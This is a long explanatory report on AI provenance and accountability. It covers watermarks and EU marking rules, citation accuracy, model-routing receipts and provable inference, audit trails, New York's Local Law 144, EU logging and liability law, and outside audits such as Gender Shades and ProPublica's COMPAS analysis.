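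Detecting a watermark in a long text is strong evidence that the model was involved, but weaker evidence that the model was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person may carry the mark if Claude only tidied or translated it. A negative result shows even less, because the text may be too short, a person may have reworded it, or it may come from a model with a different watermark or none. Simons reports Anthropic's warning that a missing mark does not mean that a human wrote the text.

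Anyone can verify a C2PA signature, but most people cannot test a text for Claude's watermark, because AI companies tightly control the detectors and their keys (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). They have good reason to, since someone with the key could put the watermark in their own text and pass it off as Claude's, and someone with unlimited use of the detector could keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flagged it. But this makes it hard for a student accused of using Claude to challenge the accusation, because the student cannot repeat the test or measure how often it is wrong.

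### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. It also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, summarises the deployers' duties as a requirement to label content that looks authentic but is not.

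Systems on the market before that date had a grace period for machine-readable marking. It ended on 2 December 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), so the duty now covers both old and new systems. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet the marking duty. Anthropic has signed it and promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that models launched in the EU on or after 2 August will mark their output from the first day. Claude's text carries a watermark, and its media files carry signed metadata. According to Every, the change applies worldwide because Anthropic cannot reliably confine it to Europe.

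The code treats very short texts differently. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in such texts, and that the threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (interview summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many social media posts are shorter than that, and detection would also be least reliable for them.

The Act exempts systems from marking to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. Claude's watermark does not seem to follow this exemption closely, given the tidied press release that Axios describes, so a reader who finds a mark cannot assume that the law required it. A provider can also comply in full while viewers see no label, because a platform may strip the metadata or never check for the watermark. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the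 University of Cambridge, who says that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

### Citations in generated text

Many AI assistants attach links to their answers. These citations are the easiest kind of provenance for an ordinary reader to check, since checking takes only a click and some reading. The reader has to check both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Courts and readers of official reports have found that cited sources sometimes don't exist. An answer can also link to a real medical journal article that contradicts the claim.

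Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, measured how often the sources that language models cite support their claims. They asked seven models 800 medical questions, then used another model to split the answers into statements and compare each with its cited sources, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments supported the automated results. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. GPT-4o did better with web search, but about 30 per cent of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported.

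These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that the faults cluster. If they were spread evenly, only about one in six answers with five statements would be free of them, but slightly more than half of the real answers were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement should therefore be more suspicious of the rest of that answer. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may well do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. The method is still useful because anyone can apply it to a new model without the developer's help.

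Even a citation that passes both checks does not show where the claim came from. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then find a page that agrees with it. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the sentence is true, but it does matter to an investigator who wants to know why an assistant gave bad advice, because the cited page may have played no part in it. An answer without citations can still be correct, but a reader who wants to check it has to find sources without any leads.

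### Which model answered?

Someone who uses an AI service sees the name of a model but usually cannot tell how the service handled the request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes how services route requests. A name ending in "latest" may point to a new version each month. A smaller model may answer when the preferred one is busy, and the system may choose automatically whether to search the web.

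Schmalbach proposes that each answer come with a "route receipt", a short record of how the service handled the request. Its required fields include the time, whether the model name referred to a fixed version or could move to a new one, whether the service substituted another model, and whether a safety filter intervened. Optional fields cover the exact version and the tools used. The receipt would leave out the model's hidden reasoning and the provider's routing rules, and the provider would have to state in it what it had redacted and why.

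In one fictional example, a company called Northstar summarises contracts with a model named "contract-pro-latest". A customer complains that a summary left out an important exception. The provenance receipt attached to the summary shows that no substitute model answered and that the system retrieved six passages, so the engineers can rule out several explanations. It also shows that the answer came from a version dated 18 April, while Northstar had tested the version of 2 March. The engineers therefore know to run both versions on the same passages.

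No such receipt is available yet. Schmalbach examined the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026. Most exposed some of the relevant facts, such as the class of service or the web searches made, but none offered a portable record for each answer. A customer therefore can't infer anything about a particular provider's honesty from the lack of a receipt. A receipt would not prove much about honesty either, because the provider writes it and none of the required fields is a signature. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model could record the name of the expensive one.

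Cryptographic proof could remove this dependence on the provider's word. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the problem that users cannot check whether the advertised model gave the answer. A routing service might have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker might have tampered with the text. With provable inference, the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For each answer, it then produces a proof that the model with those weights generated the answer. The proof is "zero-knowledge", which means that checking it does not reveal the weights.

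Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and its collaborators released in November, reduced the overhead to about 72 times per graphics processor, or 94 under the heaviest load tested. Pogorelec (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, from tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is almost 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

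Proving every answer at an overhead of 72 times would take too much computation, but an auditor could probably learn a lot from a sample. If a provider had to prove one answer in every thousand, chosen at random afterwards, the extra computation would be about 7 per cent of its normal total. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model in 5 per cent of its answers, the chance that 100 randomly chosen answers would all be genuine is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the auditor would almost certainly catch the substitution. This works only if the provider has kept what it needs to produce the proofs and cannot predict the sample.

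FlashProve still requires some trust. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote one of the two checking programs in it. But Pogorelec reports that these proofs do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a hardware alternative that uses processors able to attest that nobody has tampered with the code running on them, but users must then trust the chip and its maker.

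A valid proof also doesn't show whether the model behind the commitment is any good. It is much more useful if an outside evaluator has tested a model under the same commitment, because customers can then confirm that they are getting the model that was tested. Evaluators currently have no good way to ensure this. Even so, if a mortgage assistant looks up last month's interest rates instead of the current ones and puts them into the prompt, a proof will show only that the expected model processed that prompt.

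### Authentic, true and harmless

People mostly want to know whether a picture or an answer is true, or whether acting on it could hurt them, and knowing its origin doesn't settle either question. A signed photograph can be misleading, and a watermarked article can be entirely accurate. If BankGPT, the mortgage assistant that recommended an unsuitable loan, had supplied a cryptographic proof with each reply, the customer would have had strong evidence that the advice came from the bank's approved model, but not that the loan was suitable for her.

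That evidence would still be useful, because the bank could not suggest that she had invented the reply or that another model had produced it. The bank would have to explain why it had approved a model that gave such advice. A challenger who knows where an output came from knows whom to question. For example, the signature on Horshack's pug image led to a certificate from Nikon's service, and Nikon could revoke it.

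How much a challenger can learn depends on what the mark records. A C2PA manifest may name the photographer, although someone working under a repressive government has good reason to leave that field empty. Uuk reports that Anthropic says Claude's watermark cannot be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a man defamed in a watermarked article can use the mark to approach Anthropic but not to find out who asked Claude to write the article.

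## Does disclosure make the people responsible answer for what a system did?

After tracing a harmful output to a company, someone still has to make the company answer for it. Supporters of disclosure expect records to help, because companies can't dodge questions as easily when others can see what they did. In practice, the records' effect depends largely on whether outsiders can demand them and act on them.

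### The argument for disclosure

The argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody recorded the facts that matter to the dispute.
2. Someone independent of the company can get those records.
3. That person can judge from them whether the company acted properly.
4. If it did not, consequences can follow.

All four premises have to hold in the same case. When a customer complains about BankGPT's mortgage advice, a perfect log is of little use to her if only the bank may read it. A regulator who reads it can do little for her without some power to obtain redress. If each premise held in 70 per cent of disputes, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 24 per cent (0.7⁴). Failures probably cluster, since a weak regulator tends to lack both access and penalties, so the share could be higher, but it can't exceed the share of disputes in which the weakest premise holds.

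In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll compares how AI policy documents use the word "traceability" and concludes that it covers how and why people created a system, as well as how the system worked. By this standard, a list of BankGPT's versions would not be enough. The bank would also have to record what it wanted the assistant to do and why its staff believed this version would do it.

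Courts have long reviewed officials' decisions without being able to see what the officials were thinking. They ask whether the official had the legal power to decide, considered the relevant matters and followed a fair procedure. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, proposes that organisations keep records, from the commissioning of a system to the handling of complaints, that would let a reviewer answer similar questions about an automated decision. This approach is attractive for large neural networks, because a reviewer can find that a bank skipped a required test without understanding how the network reached its answer.

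Companies may also want outside checks for their own reasons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argues that AI developers should make "verifiable claims", meaning claims that evidence can count for or against. "We take safety seriously" is hard to test, but "two people outside the product team approved every release" is fairly easy if the records exist. The paper also recommends that standards bodies develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI. With such requirements, a careful developer could show customers and regulators how it differs from a careless one that publishes the same principles.

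### Does expecting a review improve conduct?

Records might also help before anything goes wrong. If BankGPT's engineers expect a regulator to read their approvals, they may test a new version more carefully.

Benjamin Olken found an effect of this kind outside AI, in a field experiment on more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but some villages, chosen at random, were told in advance that they would certainly be audited. Engineers later sampled the finished roads to estimate their real cost. The share of spending that had gone missing was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. The experiment supports the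 idea that expecting a review improves conduct, but mainly when the reviewers are professionals who are certain to come.

Psychological experiments also show that the kind of reviewer matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of such experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that only some forms of accountability made people think more carefully. Accountability helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it, and people who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done. Both problems arise when an engineer records the reasons for a release a week later, for a compliance officer who wants every field filled in, so that record is unlikely to prompt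 careful thought.

The claim that disclosure makes the people responsible answer for what a system did remains a reasonable conjecture for AI audit trails. Ojewale and colleagues left testing it to future field experiments. A large company could run one fairly cheaply by telling a randomly chosen half of its product teams that an outsider will read their approvals. Someone who does not know which teams were told could then count the skipped tests in each half.

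### Records made for the auditor

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the best-known reason to doubt that more checking means more control. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread through British public life and argues that much of it had become a ritual that reassured people. Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls were supposed to govern. Power thought that an organisation could then either keep its paperwork separate from its real activity, so that the audit had no effect on anything important, or change its activity to whatever was easiest to document.

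Both could happen with an AI audit trail. A bank's risk committee might approve every version of BankGPT after two minutes of discussion, and the trail would show an unbroken series of approvals. The bank might also replace a useful test that is hard to score, such as having experienced loan officers argue with the assistant for an afternoon, with a benchmark that gives a clear score for the log.

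Power's objection is strongest for entries that only record that a control took place, and weaker when an outsider can check an entry against something else. If the log gives an evaluation score, the test questions and the model version, an auditor can run the test again. If it shows that the committee approved the version at 10:02 and received the evaluation at 10:40, the log is evidence that the approval was a ritual. A company that wants its records to persuade a sceptic should therefore keep the material behind an approval, and a regulator should spend its time on that material. However, somebody has to do this slower checking, and organisations adopt rituals partly because they take little work.

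### Who may see the records?

Companies object to showing outsiders their records mainly because of trade secrecy and privacy, and both concerns have some merit. Competitors could learn a lot from the settings and data behind a credit model, and fraudsters could learn how to pass it. An applicant who suspects unequal treatment needs to compare her application with other people's, but those people did not agree to let her see their debts.

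These are good reasons to limit who sees a record, but they seldom justify withholding it from everyone. A court can read a trade secret in private, and a regulator can compare thousands of applications and publish only the result. Some AI developers already let outside evaluators read confidential material on similar terms. The main difficulty is deciding who picks the readers, because they are only weakly independent if the company chooses them and controls what they may report.

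Ojewale and colleagues concede that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from external watchdogs to developers and deployers, and that this raises the question of who controls access to the logs. When an organisation keeps no trail, journalists and researchers have to test its system from outside. Once it keeps one, it can say that its own compliance team has a far better view, which may be true, but that team reports to the people whose conduct is in question.

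Privacy rules can also limit what outsiders can check. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a tester usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which European data protection law strictly protects. An amendment to the AI Act that the European Union adopted in July 2026 lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, including that no other party may receive or access the data. This protects the people concerned, but it seems to mean that outsiders will often depend on the provider's own test.

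Internal audit trails are still useful. They can help a company's own team fix faults quickly, and they give regulators records to examine later. But they strengthen accountability to outsiders only if the law or a contract gives some outsider a right of access that the company can't withdraw when it faces difficult questions.

### Who can judge them?

Access is of little use to someone who cannot understand what they are looking at. *Seeing without Knowing*, an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford first published online in 2016, makes this point in a list of ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. An organisation can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find, and the system may have changed by the time anyone has read it. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking at people, software and institutions together, since the code alone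 may reveal little about how an organisation uses it.

In *Transparent to Whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to challenge what they see. The customer in the BankGPT case is willing, but given 40,000 log entries about prompt templates and rollout settings, she probably could not find the three that matter.

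Even an expert can't tell from the record alone whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, quotes a technical definition under which each part of a traceable product "establishes its reason for existing". It accepts that definition but observes that nothing in the traced record settles whether the promised reason is there. A log may show that an engineer loosened a safety filter "to reduce customer complaints", but whether that reason was good enough depends on how much risk the bank should have accepted.

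The argument for disclosure can still hold despite these criticisms, because it requires only one competent reader. The customer can pass the log to an ombudsman or to a lawyer with a technical adviser, as a patient takes an X-ray to a doctor. Cobbe, Lee and Singh's approach also helps, because an organisation that keeps records with a particular reviewer in mind is less likely to overwhelm that reviewer with material. However, somebody must pay the competent reader. Legislators often assume that such readers will turn up, but few did in New York.

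### Local Law 144

New York City has relied heavily on publication to regulate AI in hiring. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

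The audit centres on the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's selection rate of 0.4, divided by the men's 0.5, gives a ratio of 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law. Its drafters counted on applicants to avoid biased employers, and on the risk of federal action to push employers towards fairer tools.

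In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues studied how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

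Wright and colleagues explain why nobody could know whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other single criterion, or overrides conclusions reached by other means. The law might therefore cover only one of two employers using identical software, depending on how much weight each said it gave to the score. Each employer makes this judgement for itself and does not have to publish it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may be outside its scope, or may not use such a tool, so outsiders could not tell how many audits should have existed. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

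The published audits also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many and perhaps most of the tools on the market, in their experience, had ratios below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues say their data cannot prove that employers held back bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they did.

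Employers also have a financial incentive not to disclose. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts all year. If an employer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, its expected cost is $5,475. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and such a suit can cost far more than the fine. A lawyer's advice to stay quiet would therefore be commercially sensible. An employer that never commissions an audit is safer still, because it has no damaging figures to hide.

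Employers also choose and pay their auditors. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors hired by factories often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. When auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a common fund and spot-checked, they reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. New York's law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but it lets the employer hire them. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules also leave it to auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

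Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and they show that this missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. If the tool in the example with 200 applicants had also rejected ten people who did not state their sex, and all ten were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 110 and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.73.

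The audits were also poor records. The city kept no public archive, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues lost one report when it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. Six researchers, the kind of critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman had in mind, spent hundreds of hours on the search and analysis, which an applicant with an interview in a few days could hardly have done.

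### What the state auditors found

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but it had received none by September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were behaving well, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them would not know to complain.

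In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The assessment covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective".

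*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors placed 12 test calls to the city's helpline to see what happened to people who tried to complain, and most never reached the department.

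Both sides looked at the same companies, so the difference of 1 to 17 is probably due more to the reviewers than to the employers. The department could have found more problems without a new law, but better reviewers would not have solved everything. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. It was relying on employers to publish the facts that would show the law covered them.

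Local Law 144 produced the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues needed to show how much missing data matters. It also changed some conduct. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, although no one knows whether its human recruiters are any fairer. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If the number of published audits rises sharply under stricter enforcement, with the legal definition unchanged, that would be good evidence that many employers that had published nothing should have published audits all along.

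New York's experience is strong evidence that publication alone does not make companies answer for their systems. It is much weaker evidence against disclosure backed by inspection and penalties, because the city hardly tried that.

### European rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act relies more on records that authorities can demand than on publication. Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation.

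Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out the purposes that logs must serve, but mostly leaves providers to work out which events to record. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match, and which people verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit models, so two banks could both comply even if one bank's logs were much more useful to an investigator than the other's. Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident storage, so a bank could comply with a log that it can edit without detection.

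Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26 and must also inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This duty to inform goes further than the New York rule, because an employer cannot escape it by saying that a person made the final choice. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer. Six months is short for other organizations, because many people take longer to discover a harm and find out which system caused it.

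These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

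The European Union applies the high-risk rules to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without keeping the logs the Act requires. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working systems, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid improvements.

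Once the duty applies, a market surveillance authority will be able to request a provider's logs if it gives reasons. A refused applicant will have no such right under these articles. The amendment also gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor, stronger powers over the systems it oversees directly. It can enter a company's premises, question staff about what it finds, and order the company to preserve documents. It can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but the experience in New York suggests that the AI Office may not have enough skilled people to use these powers.

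### An explanation for a refused phone contract

People who want an answer about their own case already have a different European right. In Austria, a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The customer, identified as CK, asked how the firm had reached its assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, but the Vienna city authority declined to enforce that finding because it thought the firm had already told her enough. She challenged the authority's decision, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

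The Court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a person in CK's position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

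Such an explanation could be much more useful than an American refusal notice that says only "length of residence". It might tell an applicant that two more years at the same address would have raised her score from 571 to 604, above the cut-off of 600. She could then check whether the lender had her address history right, or wait. She still could not tell whether the lender had calculated her score correctly, or whether it is reasonable to judge people by how often they move.

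Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a firm must give any information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. This is a practical way to keep the firm from deciding alone who reads its records. The authority or court can see more than it passes on, so an applicant can benefit from a record that she never reads.

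The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may not be entitled to this explanation. The applicant has a good argument that the decision was automated if the employee merely approves whatever the software recommends, but she may need the bank's internal records to show that this is what happened.

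### When withholding evidence counts against a company

Under most disclosure rules, a company that keeps poor records or withholds them gains from the resulting uncertainty, because the injured person usually has to prove the case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes this for some kinds of harm. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

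Suppose an insulin pump with AI dosing software gives a patient far too much insulin overnight, and she is hospitalized. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, and her glucose readings and hospital notes might be enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the dosing log, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the pump was defective.

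The patient must still prove her injury and connect it to the defect, although the court will also presume the connection if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that somebody entered the wrong body weight. But because withholding evidence is no longer a safe defence, a manufacturer has every reason to produce a log that clears it and gains much less by holding back a damaging one.

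A manufacturer could still try to avoid having a log at all, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. The directive partly deals with this by also requiring courts to presume a defect when the claimant shows that a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Its preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. For the pump, however, the AI Act's logging duty does not begin until August 2028. Even after that, the Act allows companies to delete logs after six months unless other law requires otherwise, while the directive gives injured people three years to sue from the time they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A company could lawfully delete a log in month seven and tell the court in month ten that it has nothing to disclose. The patient would then have to rely on another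 rule, which helps claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving a technically complex case but still requires them to show that a defect was likely.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it does not help a European applicant who loses a loan or a job because of a faulty score. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence in a wider range of claims, again with a presumption against those who refused. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant may still be entitled to an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, and if the explanation suggests discrimination, she can use it in a discrimination claim.

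## When have outsiders exposed a fault from the outputs alone?

Researchers, journalists and opposing lawyers often have no right to see a company's records, yet they have exposed serious faults without that access. Some ran black-box audits, which test a system using only its inputs and outputs. Others checked a single published document against a library or a court database.

### Gender Shades

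In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ all sold software that labelled a photographed face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one standard set of test photographs for facial analysis and 86.2 per cent of another. A high overall score on such a set can hide a large fault. If darker-skinned women make up 5 per cent of the photographs, a classifier that mislabels a third of those women and no one else still scores 98 per cent.

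Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They grouped the faces by gender and skin type, using a dermatological scale for skin type, and sent them to each company's public interface. They needed no code, logs or training data. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, according to the first page of their paper, so the audit was not entirely external in Microsoft's case. But any customer could have used the same method.

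All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent. None had an error rate above 1 per cent on lighter-skinned men.

The companies received the results shortly before publication and later released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes a second test in August 2018, which used the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos.

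| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues say this kind of third-party scrutiny "led to fairer AI systems". The table supports that claim but doesn't prove it. Face recognition was improving quickly, so the three companies might have released better versions anyway. The results for Amazon and Kairos make this less likely, because general progress should have helped them too, yet in 2018 they were still about as bad as the three had been in 2017. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they could have improved a great deal from an even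 worse start. The named companies also weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how much they were already spending on the problem.

Even if the audit did cause the improvement, publicity may not have been the reason. The audit embarrassed the companies, but it also gave them a precise description of the fault, and some engineers would have fixed it after a private letter. Separating the two effects would take an experiment in which some companies, chosen at random, got only the letter.

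Later evidence makes it more likely that the audits had an effect. After *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon, Amazon released an update too. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several facial analysis tasks on a new set of celebrity photographs. For both Amazon and Microsoft, the gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task that outsiders had publicly audited. General progress would probably have narrowed the gaps in the other tasks as well. The finding also suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders measure, and *Saving Face* warns that a narrow audit lets them overfit their improvements to the tested task. A customer who bought the software to estimate ages could not assume that fairer gender labels meant fairer age estimates.

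### ProPublica and COMPAS

Nobody defended mislabelling a third of darker-skinned women, but when outsiders audited a score used in American criminal courts and found an equally real disparity, the vendor denied that it was a fault.

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now called equivant), estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that Northpointe did not publish how it calculated the scores. Shortly before the report came out, the company described the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

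The journalists worked instead from the scores, which they obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how they compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with whether those defendants reoffended over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

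Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high COMPAS score. Among defendants who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. COMPAS therefore overestimated risk more often for black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants, and both errors favoured white defendants.

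equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that these statistics ignore the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company preferred to ask how often a given score proved right. On that measure the groups looked much more alike: of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants reoffended.

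Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose a score labels people as high or low risk in two groups of 900 each. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 30 per cent of those labelled low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 50% | 40% |
| Labelled high risk | 600, of whom 360 reoffend | 300, of whom 180 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 300, of whom 90 reoffend | 600, of whom 180 reoffend |
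| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 240 of 450 (53%) | 120 of 540 (22%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 90 of 450 (20%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |

A judge can read a "high risk" label the same way for either group, but among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get it as those in group B.

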